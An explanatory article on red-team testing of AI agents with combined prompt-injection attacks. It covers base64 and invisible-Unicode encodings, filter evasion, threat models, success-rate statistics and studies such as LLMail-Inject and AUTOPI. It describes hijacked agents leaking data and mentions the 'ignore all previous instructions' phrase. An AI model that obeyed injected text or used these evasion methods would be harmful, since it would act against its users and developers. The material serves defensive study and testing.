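# Combined attacks on AI agents: how red teams test prompt injection together with encodings and multi-step tool use

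## Agents, prompt injection and encodings

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as email, a web browser or a code shell, and reading what they return. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an instruction that overrides those of the application or the user. The term dates from 2022, when most applications at risk could only return text. An agent can also send emails or delete files, so an injected instruction can now have effects outside the conversation.

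Organisations that run AI agents test them for prompt injection using red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission and report what worked. Red teams often combine techniques. For example, they may plant an instruction in a document the agent will open, write it in an unusual encoding, and aim it at a task that takes several tool calls. An attack that uses two or more techniques, at once or in sequence, is called a combined attack, though some researchers prefer "compositional" or "composite".

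### One task, step by step

*OpenAI harmony response format* (OpenAI, 2025), a guide for developers who run OpenAI's gpt-oss models themselves, shows a weather request as the model receives it. The text begins with a short system message that gives the model its identity, the current date and the expected level of reasoning. A separate message contains the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. These ask for a friendly tone and list the available functions, including one that returns the current weather for a place. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows. The model writes a short note to itself that it needs the weather function, then writes a tool call and stops. The tool call is also text, made up of the function's name and the argument "San Francisco".

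The application, which is ordinary software, recognises the call, queries the weather service and adds the reply, "sunny, 20 degrees", to the conversation as a new message. It then passes the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. The loop runs until the model marks its turn as finished.

Besides the model, the developer, the user and the weather service have now written into this conversation. The weather service added two harmless values, but a tool that fetches a web page or searches an inbox returns whatever a stranger chose to write there. The application sends the accumulated conversation back to the model at every step, so a sentence that arrives with the second tool call is normally still in the model's input at the ninth.

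### Why data can act as an instruction

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, represents the model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories, and replies from other agents. In the weather task, d is the service's reply. The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as information.

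The notation separates the three parts, but the model receives them as one sequence. Software first turns them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them end to end, with special markers to label each part's role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network then process every token, regardless of how trusted its source is. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the prompt p and the data d joined as strings. Joining them does not prevent d from containing an instruction.

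SQL injection is a similar problem to prompt injection, and engineers have largely solved it. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by putting the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine never executes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such slot. They only predict the next token from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind. This looks right for current designs, but it may be too strong a claim about language models in general. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a model that rotates the internal vectors of data tokens, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data.

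Developers mostly rely on training instead. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from and gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025). (A reorganised version replaced it in October 2026, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.) Models learn to follow such rules with varying reliability, and the software does not enforce them.

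*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how the learned rule fails. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For text that the model had produced as private reasoning, the classifier's average probability of reasoning was 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's. In this test, how the text sounded affected the classification more than its markers did.

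In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the same measure of role confusion, from 2% where the model confused the roles least to 70% where it confused them most. This association does not prove that role confusion caused the attacks to succeed. Outside testers also cannot repeat the measurement on a closed commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. Still, role confusion may explain why testers see injected commands in web pages work when they sound like a user.

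### Who writes the text, and what it overrides

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tries to write a u that overrides s, for example to make a shop's support assistant recommend a competitor. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places text in d that overrides the user's request, the developer's instructions or both. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the CV, and the system complies, which deceives the recruiter.

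A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get a model to produce what its safety training makes it refuse. The model's maker sets these rules, and they apply even when the model is used outside any application. This helps distinguish jailbreaks from injections, because Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if an application or a user has given the model instructions that the attack can displace.

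People often conflate jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the literature distinguishes them in different ways. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by what the attacker wants, which is prohibited content in a jailbreak and control of the task in an injection. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so on their account a single attack can be both, such as a web page that gets an agent to write something its safety training forbids. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that the two often compound in practice, since a hijacked agent may then use its tools unsafely.

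The second approach suits agent testing better because it records who is harmed. It also helps identify mislabelled evidence. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted public collections of attacks, they found that 20 of the 24 templates in one agent safety benchmark were jailbreaks aimed at safety training. Those templates would be of little use to a company worried about attacks in emails from strangers.

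### What an encoding changes

An encoding rewrites text in a form that can be converted back. Base64, which email systems use to carry attachments, rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols. It uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. Other disguises use Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look alike on most screens but have different numbers, and some characters, such as the zero-width space, have a number but no visible shape.

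The phrase "good morning" shows what each of these does. Suppose a simple filter searches incoming text for that phrase, character by character.

| Form of the phrase | What a person sees | What the filter finds | What the model may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | good morning | A match | good morning |
| Base64 | Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n | Nothing | good morning, if the model can decode it or has a tool that can |
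| Each "o" replaced by its Cyrillic twin | good morning | Nothing | good morning, or an odd misspelling of it |
| Zero-width characters between the letters | good morning | Nothing | good morning, broken into unfamiliar pieces |

Base64 hides the phrase from both a person and the filter, though the string looks conspicuous. The Unicode versions look normal to a person, but the filter fails to match them. In all three cases, the model receives different tokens from those of the plain phrase and has to recover the meaning from them, much as a reader works out a mistyped word.

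Damianakis and Psounis say such disguises are useful because models can read forms of text that defences do not inspect. Detectors often handle only plain English, and few of the attacks that developers train models to resist are encoded. A filter can narrow this gap by decoding and cleaning text before searching it. David C objects to phrase-blocking because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, so even a filter that undoes every encoding still has to deal with ordinary paraphrases.

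Encoding an injection can also make it less likely to work. The model may fail to decode the text, or decode it and treat it as a curiosity instead of a command. If no filter or reviewer would block the plain version and the model would obey it, encoding adds this risk with no benefit.

### Delivery, construction, goal and search

"The agent fell to a base64 attack" is a common sort of finding, and an incomplete one. It leaves out whether the text came from the user or from a stranger's email, what the attacker got, and how many versions somebody tried first. Damianakis and Psounis keep four things apart:

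- Delivery is how the text reaches the model: by which channel, from whom, in what file or image, over how many turns.
- Construction is how someone built the text to make the model comply, whether by a bare command, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a fictional setting.
- The goal is what the attacker wants, such as a leaked file or a changed recommendation.
- The search method is how the attacker found the wording: by hand, with another language model, or with an optimisation program.

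In the CV case, the delivery is a third-party document with a hidden line, the construction is a plain command, the goal is an interview, and the search method is presumably a few minutes of typing. Each of these could change independently. Hidden text can fall under delivery or construction. White text on a white page belongs to delivery because it hides words from the recruiter but reaches the model as ordinary characters. Invisible Unicode characters change what the model itself receives, so Damianakis and Psounis class them as construction.

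Surveys often mix the four. *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) lists base64 three times: as a technique of direct injection, as a form of indirect injection alongside hidden image metadata, and in a general list of attack patterns. Each entry is defensible on its own, but a tester who ticked off all three would have tested one construction and believed it was three. Datasets have the same problem. None of the twenty public collections that Damianakis and Psounis merged used a standard set of attack categories.

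In the combined attack described at the start, the planted document delivers the malicious instructions, and the encoding is part of how they are constructed. The tool calls are part of the task the agent was already doing.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached. A scenario is a test case that combines a user's task, a place where attacker text can appear, and an attacker's goal. The two rates can differ widely. If a red team makes 100 attempts on each of ten scenarios, and gets one success in each of eight scenarios and none in the other two, the ASR is 0.8% by attempt and 80% by scenario.

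Published success rates show the same spread. The US standards institute NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so the success rate counted by model was 100%. In two other competitions whose records Damianakis and Psounis collected, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded.

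Their formula for the attacker's problem brings out a second difficulty. Let x be the injected text, R the model's response, O the attacker's objective, and J a judge that returns "true" when R achieves O. A model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so each x has a probability of success, and the attacker looks for the highest one:

sup over x of Pr[ J(R, O) = true ]

A measured ASR is an average over the texts that testers tried. The formula instead uses the highest success probability that any text reaches or approaches (the supremum, written "sup"). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no test comes close to covering them. A low average therefore doesn't rule out a text that works nearly every time. In its hijacking tests, NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, resisted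 known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose sharply once testers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. A detector can correctly flag a planted instruction that the model then ignores. The judge of an attack on an agent must count it as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending out a file or making a payment.

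### What combining might add

Attackers do combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and found that the median template used three techniques. Of the 252 templates that disguised their text, by encoding or other means, only four used no other technique. These counts describe what people write and don't show that every technique helps, since people also add techniques out of habit or because they don't know which one makes the attack work.

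A combined attack may work better than any of its parts alone. Planting text in content the agent reads reaches an agent the attacker can't message directly, encoding the text may get it past a filter that would have caught the plain version, and a task with several tool calls gives the injected instructions tools to act through. But a combined attack may also work less well, because each added element can fail. If an attack needs five steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time.

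The question is whether combining techniques makes an attack succeed when its parts would fail, and whether it would do so outside a laboratory, against a system with its filters switched on and an owner who may notice the failed attempts. Vendors have confirmed working injections against deployed products, so the danger is real, but it is much harder to establish whether the combination made them work.

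## Setting the attacker's powers and choosing what to combine

A red team first decides which attacker to imitate and writes a threat model, a description of what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and how often they may try. The team needs this description to choose sensibly which techniques to combine. For example, encoding an instruction to get it past a filter is pointless if the testers have switched the filter off.

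### Three published threat models

Three tests of AI agents show how much threat models can differ. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each entry was a single email. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them, and the entry succeeded if the assistant then sent an unrequested email with the address and content the organisers had specified. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that NIST helped analyse. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a follow-up to their survey, use a language model to write and revise the injections.

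| | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | AUTOPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | The subject and body of one email | A fixed part of one email, file or web page | Text at the points the benchmark opens to attack |
| What they know | How the assistant finds emails and how each defence works, but not the system prompt or the tool's exact name | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to cause | The user's task and the attacker's goal, but not the system prompt or the defences |
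| What they see after a try | Which stages the email passed, but not the assistant's reply | The agent's response | Whether the attack worked, and a transcript of the agent's visible actions |
| How often they may try | Repeatedly, with no penalty for failure | Repeatedly, but with no chance to answer the agent | Up to 601 times per scenario |
| Filters | On | Off | None added in the main tests |

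The threats a finding covers depend on what the attacker can write to. If testers edit a page that only employees can change, a successful attack shows a risk from dishonest employees and stolen accounts, but is little evidence of a risk from strangers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a typical limit for indirect injection, in which the attacker can add text to what the agent's tools return but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the agent's earlier actions.

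The position of the text matters too. In LLMail-Inject, teams attacking GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models used, succeeded least often when the assistant read only two emails and the attacker's came last. They succeeded more often when it read ten, so a test with only two emails would have made that assistant look safer than it was.

The attacker's knowledge can matter just as much. Participants in the Arena knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including details such as the identifier of a particular email. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have to discover such details separately. A success in the Arena therefore shows that the agent will carry out the harmful action for somebody who has this information, but not whether a stranger could get it.

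For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, since the results average what 464 people happened to try, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful in AUTOPI, where the attacker is also unusually well informed. They say their numbers favour the attacker, but are neither an estimate of the risk from real attackers nor an upper bound on what other attackers could do.

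### Attempts, feedback and filters

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase of LLMail-Inject succeeded, but participants could keep trying, and many teams eventually succeeded. In one task, they had to make GPT-4o-mini leak a profit forecast from another email. Of the teams that attempted this against a text classifier trained to recognise injections, 60% eventually succeeded. The figure fell to 32% when a second language model checked the emails, and to 17% when the organisers ran all their defences together.

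Across all tasks, teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 506 for the language-model checker, though the numbers varied widely between teams. Allowing an attacker only ten tries will therefore usually make both defences look better than they are against someone who has the time to run a script that makes many more. However, someone might well notice 506 suspicious emails to one inbox. A test report needs to give the number of attempts allowed beside every success rate so that readers can judge which case applies.

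AUTOPI's results show the same effect with an automated attacker. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, one fixed injection worked in 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The attacker succeeded in 68.2% when it could rewrite that injection up to 600 times after seeing what went wrong.

Feedback makes each of those tries more useful. Participants in LLMail-Inject learned separately whether an email had reached the assistant, escaped detection, triggered the tool, and produced the right address and content, so they could work on one obstacle at a time. A deployed product would rarely give this feedback, and without it an attacker may not know whether the filter caught the email or the model ignored it.

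The choice with the most direct bearing on combined attacks is whether the filters are on. The organisers of LLMail-Inject recorded what the assistant did even with emails that a detector had caught, so it is possible to compare the two groups:

| Main phase of LLMail-Inject | Emails the defences missed | Emails the defences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Triggered the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
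| Also had the right address and content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (12%) |

If the organisers had ignored the detectors when scoring, about 6.6% of all submissions would have counted as successes instead of 0.8%. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the gap between the columns as a trade-off between evading detection and getting the assistant to act. This is plausible, since a blunt command is easy for the assistant to follow and for a detector to spot. But some emails probably escaped detection because they were too vague or unfinished to look like attacks, and those would have failed anyway.

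"Filters on" can also mean different things. For a second phase, the organisers updated their detectors, added a blocklist based on earlier attacks and strengthened the assistant's instructions. Nobody then beat the full set of defences when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. The organisers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

### Knowing a defence and learning by trial

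Test reports often call an attacker "adaptive", but the word has two meanings. According to He and colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who improves an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. They suggest calling the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

An attacker who knows the defenses and one who doesn't can end up using the same attack. If a company's filter only works on English, an attacker who knows this can translate an injection and send it once. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter might try the same translation only after two hundred failures. Both exploit the same weakness, but the second attacker's failures give the company two hundred chances to notice the attack.

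Participants in LLMail-Inject were adaptive in both senses, because they had descriptions of the defences and could try repeatedly. AUTOPI's attacker learns from its failures but gets no information about defences. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks without adjusting them to the results, though somebody may have written those attacks with a particular defence in mind. In security testing, "adaptive" normally means that the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target responds, so a buyer offered an adaptive test should still ask what the attacker will know about the filters.

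### A catalogue of constructions

Once the threat model is settled, the testers need a list of techniques to choose from. Damianakis and Psounis published one in October 2026 called PIAtlas. It classifies attacks only by their construction, and leaves out delivery, goals and search methods. To derive it, they imagined that the attacker's request was fixed and asked what else in the text could affect whether a model complies. They came up with six answers, which became the six classes of PIAtlas:

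| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of LLMail-Inject templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example by imitating the format of a tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter or reviewer, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
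| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for example by claiming to be the user's boss | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, for example by setting up a role-play | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms. One attack can belong to several classes. Even a plain command counts as instruction manipulation.

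Damianakis and Psounis say that the choice of six classes is a judgement about how to divide the subject. To check it, they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, the other 709 described something other than construction, such as delivery, and none required a seventh class. Because they did the sorting themselves, this is weak evidence that six is the right number. Still, a tester who uses the list is unlikely to overlook a whole kind of construction that somebody has already described.

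### How the corpus was made

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets released between 2022 and May 2026 to see which constructions people use. They chose datasets that anyone could download, that labelled their attacks in some way, and whose licences allowed redistribution. Almost half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and removing these left 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

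That number is a poor measure of how much is known about attacks on agents. About 94% of the instructions come from public games and competitions, and half come from two related games in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret. Far fewer come from the well-known benchmarks for agents that use tools. AgentDojo supplied 46 and InjecAgent 62. Some of the game entries are not attacks. The merging process removed only exact copies, so two entries that differ by a comma both remain.

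Damianakis and Psounis labelled a much smaller part of the corpus, 8,663 templates. A template is the reusable wording of an attack, with the specific request taken out where possible. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 were a sample from the main phase of LLMail-Inject. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, listed every technique it found in each template and quoted the words that showed each one.

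One of the two researchers then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. But the complete list of techniques matched for only 56% of templates, so the labels are much more reliable for classes than for exact combinations of techniques. The only human labeller had also helped write the definitions, so the check shows that the model applied the scheme as its creators intended, but somebody else might apply it differently.

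### What a typical attack combines

The median benchmark template uses three techniques and belongs to two classes. About 38% of templates belong to a single class, and none belong to more than five. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that combining is normal, though most attacks draw on only a few classes.

This description is accurate, but the combinations are simpler than they sound. Nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation because an injection has to include an instruction, so a template with two classes usually combines an instruction with one other thing. Similarly, the labelling rules normally count the missing request as a plain command, and that command is often one of the three techniques.

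The median also depends heavily on one source. Agent Security Bench, a large benchmark of agents with tools, provides 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. These were made by putting 400 tool names into five standard wrappers, so those wrappers strongly influence what a "typical" attack looks like.

The benchmarks also leave out many kinds of attack. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent use essentially two classes, instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and its relative AgentDyn add social engineering and a little obfuscation. Output coercion is almost absent from the four, and none includes scenario framing, so a model could score perfectly on all of them and still obey an injection that begins by setting up a game.

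The LLMail-Inject emails, which people sent to attack a live defence, used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than the benchmark templates did, as the table of classes shows. Correcting for labelling errors lowers the share of emails with obfuscation to 63% and the share with social engineering to 59%, but the difference remains.

This may not generalise, because it comes from one contest about one kind of assistant, and a persistent team could skew the counts by submitting hundreds of variations on the same email. The sample also over-represents emails that triggered the tool, because it comes from a part of the data that includes every such submission. Still, a red team that only reuses benchmark attacks will probably miss much of what a determined person would try against a filter.

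### Why popularity is weak evidence

Most competition entries fail, so the data do not show that these combinations are popular because they work. About 2% of distinct submissions succeeded overall, with rates of 1.4% in LLMail-Inject and 4.9% in an earlier contest where participants tried to extract a secret from a chatbot's instructions.

Looking only at the successful emails can also mislead. Suppose 76% of all emails imitate a system message and doing so makes no difference. About 76% of the successful emails will then imitate one too, and someone who studied only those could easily conclude that the imitation was the main reason they worked.

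Participants in LLMail-Inject got feedback on the whole email, not on each technique in it. People tend to keep what seems to work, so a technique that lasts through hundreds of revisions may well help the attack. But if a team added a fake system message and a claim of urgency together and the email got through, the team had good reason to keep both, even if one did nothing.

The Arena's data have the same limitation. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe and group the strategies in the submissions, then checked the results by hand and settled on a list of 27. Attempts used about four strategies on average. The most successful strategy was planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own. Attempts that included it succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. Those attempts typically used several other strategies too, so the difference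 can't be credited to fake reasoning alone. The difference may also reflect who used the strategy, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Disclosed attacks also suggest what to test. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen that security researchers had demonstrated against products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack's assistant. All of them used instruction manipulation, five added structural spoofing, and none needed more than three classes. The clever part was often the delivery, such as a comment that people could not see on the page. Because these are only the attacks that somebody chose to publish, they are weak evidence of how common each class is, but they suggest that a serious attack need not be elaborate.

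### Tools that build combinations

Some testing tools assemble combined attacks automatically. Promptfoo's *Composite Jailbreaks Strategy* documents one that offers ten ways to frame a request, such as posing as a researcher, and eight ways to disguise its text, such as base64. The tester picks from both lists and decides whether to disguise the request before or after framing it. The tool can then try every pairing or apply all the selected methods at once.

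According to Promptfoo, composite attacks are often more effective than single techniques. It gives several reasons, including that techniques can reinforce each other, but no measurements. Its composite feature is designed for jailbreaks and rewrites a prompt. Testers have to set up a separate test to see what happens when the text arrives in a document during a longer task.

Atta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, present a tool aimed at agents with memory, document search and connected software. It has 49 techniques, and they calculate that these can produce up to 2,822,400 different attacks. Most of that number comes from varying the wording:

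49 techniques × 5 variants × 1,920 instructions × 6 attack stages = 2,822,400

Only five of the 49 techniques are ready-made combinations of several layers. The tool can also create more combinations by adding a technique from another category after repeated failures.

Atta and colleagues report that the layered attacks had the highest success rates on all five platforms they tested. These rates are hard to interpret because the tool scores an attack by searching the model's reply for phrases that suggest compliance, such as a statement that it will now carry out the instruction. The tool can count an attack as successful when the model only announces an action, and it may miss an action the model performs without announcing it.

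Their explanation of why layers help has a problem too. They suppose that several independent filters inspect an attack, where filter i detects it with probability pᵢ, and give the combined probability of detection as the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This is the probability that every filter detects it. If one detection is enough to block the attack, as it was when LLMail-Inject ran all its defences together, the correct formula is:

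1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If two filters each catch half of all attacks, the product gives a detection rate of 25%, but the correct formula gives 75%. Extra layers can still help the attacker if each makes the text harder for the filters to recognise, but that effect would have to appear as lower values of pᵢ. Atta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure detection layer by layer.

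### Trying many or choosing a few

A tester with such a tool can run every combination it offers and see which succeed, or choose a few beforehand and test those thoroughly. The better choice depends on what the client wants to know.

Trying many attacks is the natural way to find out whether an agent can be hijacked at all, but testers may read too much into whichever one works. Promptfoo's two lists give 80 pairings. If each had a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries were independent, running every pairing once would produce at least one success about 55% of the time. The successful pairing would look special even though it was no better than the other 79. Testers can guard against this mistake by running the successful pairing again. In the Arena, attacks that had worked once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

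Choosing the combinations in advance suits a client who wants to know whether combined attacks are a particular weakness, or which defence to buy. Every combination gets the same number of tries, so the results are comparable, and nobody can quietly drop the ones that failed. But the test will miss whatever its designers didn't think of.

Planning by class is more manageable because there are 561 possible pairs of PIAtlas techniques but only 15 pairs of classes. Damianakis and Psounis suggest testing each class by itself and then adding the classes that people commonly use with it. They have not shown that this finds weaknesses faster, and common combinations may be common for no good reason. The approach does at least ensure that single techniques are tested fairly.

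AUTOPI (Damianakis and Psounis) tested only the first part of this plan. It asked for one specific technique per injection and left deliberate stacking for later work. On AgentDojo, the injections that succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B in this sweep had a median length of 31 words and generally relied on one or two constructions. A red team that tested only elaborate combinations might have missed that a sentence or two was enough.

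## Testing what encodings add

The short injections that worked in AUTOPI had no filter to get past. If attackers encode text to get it past filters, an encoding should help only where the filter cannot read the encoded text but the model, or a tool it uses, can.

### When an encoding should help

Encoded text falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the filter can read it and whether the agent can read it directly or with a tool.

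| Filter can read it | Agent can read it | Predicted effect of encoding the injection |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It gets past the filter and may work |
| Yes | Yes | The filter treats it much like the plain version, so the attacker gains nothing |
| No | No | It gets past the filter but has no effect |
| Yes | No | The filter may block something that the agent would have ignored anyway |

A test that runs only the filter can mislead because it counts a bypass whenever the filter misses the encoded text, even if the agent could not understand that text.

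In practice, filters and agents can often read an encoding some of the time. Let c be the probability that the filter catches the plain injection, and a the probability that the agent obeys it if it gets through. Let c′ and a′ be the same probabilities for the encoded version, so a′ is low if the agent often fails to decode the text. Encoding improves the attacker's chances when:

(1 − c′) × a′ > (1 − c) × a

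Suppose the filter catches 90% of plain injections and the agent obeys half of the rest, so 5% succeed. Encoding the injections lowers the filter's catch rate to 5%, but the agent obeys only 10% of those that get through, so 9.5% succeed. Encoding therefore nearly doubles the success rate when the filter is on. With the filter off, it cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%.

Jailbreaks complicate this because a model's safety training works somewhat like a filter inside the model. According to a common explanation described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), encoded jailbreaks work because the request looks so unlike the examples in safety training that the model doesn't refuse it. In that case, a′ could be higher than a, and encoding could help even without a separate filter. The same could happen with injections, since developers also train models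 to resist those. If encoded injections succeed more often than plain ones with the filters off, the likely reason is a gap in the model's training.

### Chained encodings in 2024

Some of the early evidence on combined encodings comes from chatbot jailbreaks. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) collected 20 reversible ways to transform text, such as Base64, Morse code and reversed spelling, and wrote a program to chain them at random. Each prompt explained the chain step by step, gave a worked example, and then made a harmful request. The request, the model's reply or both were encoded, depending on the version.

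Huang used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Another language model judged the replies, and the attack counted as successful on a request if at least one of 25 random chains produced an unsafe answer. It succeeded on 83.8% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.1% against GPT-4o and 91.2% against Claude 3 Opus.

These rates depend heavily on the 25 tries, and Huang reports low success with only one. If tries were independent and equally likely to work, a 7% to 9% success rate per try would produce the same totals. Repeated tries also magnify the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly called a safe reply unsafe 1% of the time, about 22% of requests that received 25 safe replies would still have at least one false success.

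Huang also tried each of the 20 transformations on its own and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. This did about as well as the 25 random chains, which suggests an average chain was roughly as effective as an average single transformation. Chaining mainly gave the attacker more things to try, since there are only 20 single transformations but thousands of possible chains. That is useful to an attacker who can make many attempts, but much less useful to one who can send only one email.

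The models have changed since then, so Huang's percentages are weak evidence about a system deployed in late 2026. Agents also differ from the chatbots of 2024 in that many can run code, which may let them decode text that the model can't read unaided. Some newer filters decode text before checking it. An outsider who plants text in a document is in a weaker position than Huang's user, who could explain the encoding to the model at length.

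Encodings did poorly in a later exercise with a small model. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of seven families of techniques, at 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%). Requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. The encoding and obfuscation family also included misspellings, paraphrases and less common languages, and most conversations combined several techniques. A model that small may have failed to decode much of what the students sent.

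### Whether an agent can read invisible text

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models could read text that people cannot see, using two encodings. One spelled out a message using zero-width characters as binary digits. The other used Unicode's Tags block, a range of invisible counterparts to ordinary keyboard characters. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in these tag characters. Graves cites a 2024 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger used tag characters to extract data from Microsoft Copilot.

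Graves took 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a particular wrong answer. The reply showed whether the model had followed the visible question or the hidden text, so the test needed no harmful requests. Graves ran the questions on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 replies, including some to questions with no hidden text.

| Model | Followed the hidden text without a code tool | Followed it with a code tool |
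|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made a large difference because the model could write a short program to decode the characters. A red team that tests the model as a chatbot could therefore conclude that it can't read an encoding that the deployed agent reads easily.

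However, these averages include trials in which the system prompt told the model that hidden characters were present, and often how to decode them, so they partly reflect what the models can do when prompted to look. With no hint, models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time without the tool, and between 0% and 11% with it. Graves points out that an attacker who controls only a document could not put hints in the system prompt. The lower figures are therefore the relevant ones for a company worried about strangers' emails.

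The results also varied by encoding. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages but almost none of the tag-character ones. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag-character messages and between 48% and 68% of the zero-width ones. Testing one encoding is therefore not enough to show that an agent resists invisible text.

Graves also compared a mild hidden instruction with an explicit command to ignore all previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed the explicit command less often than the mild one (23.9% against 32.0%), while Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often (59.6% against 43.7%). But the explicit command always came with full decoding instructions, and the averages for the mild version seem to include trials with no hints. The explicit wording may therefore have lowered Opus 4's rate by more than the measured 8.1 points, and the hints may account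 for all of Sonnet 4's increase.

Both companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are dated. The method is still useful because a red team can hide a harmless instruction to check whether an agent reads a given encoding before spending time on attacks that use it.

### Encoded injections against agents

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offers a much larger set of attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues tagged by strategy.

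| Tag | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning (the best strategy) | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Encoded or obfuscated text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Multilingual text | 1,550 | 1.9% |

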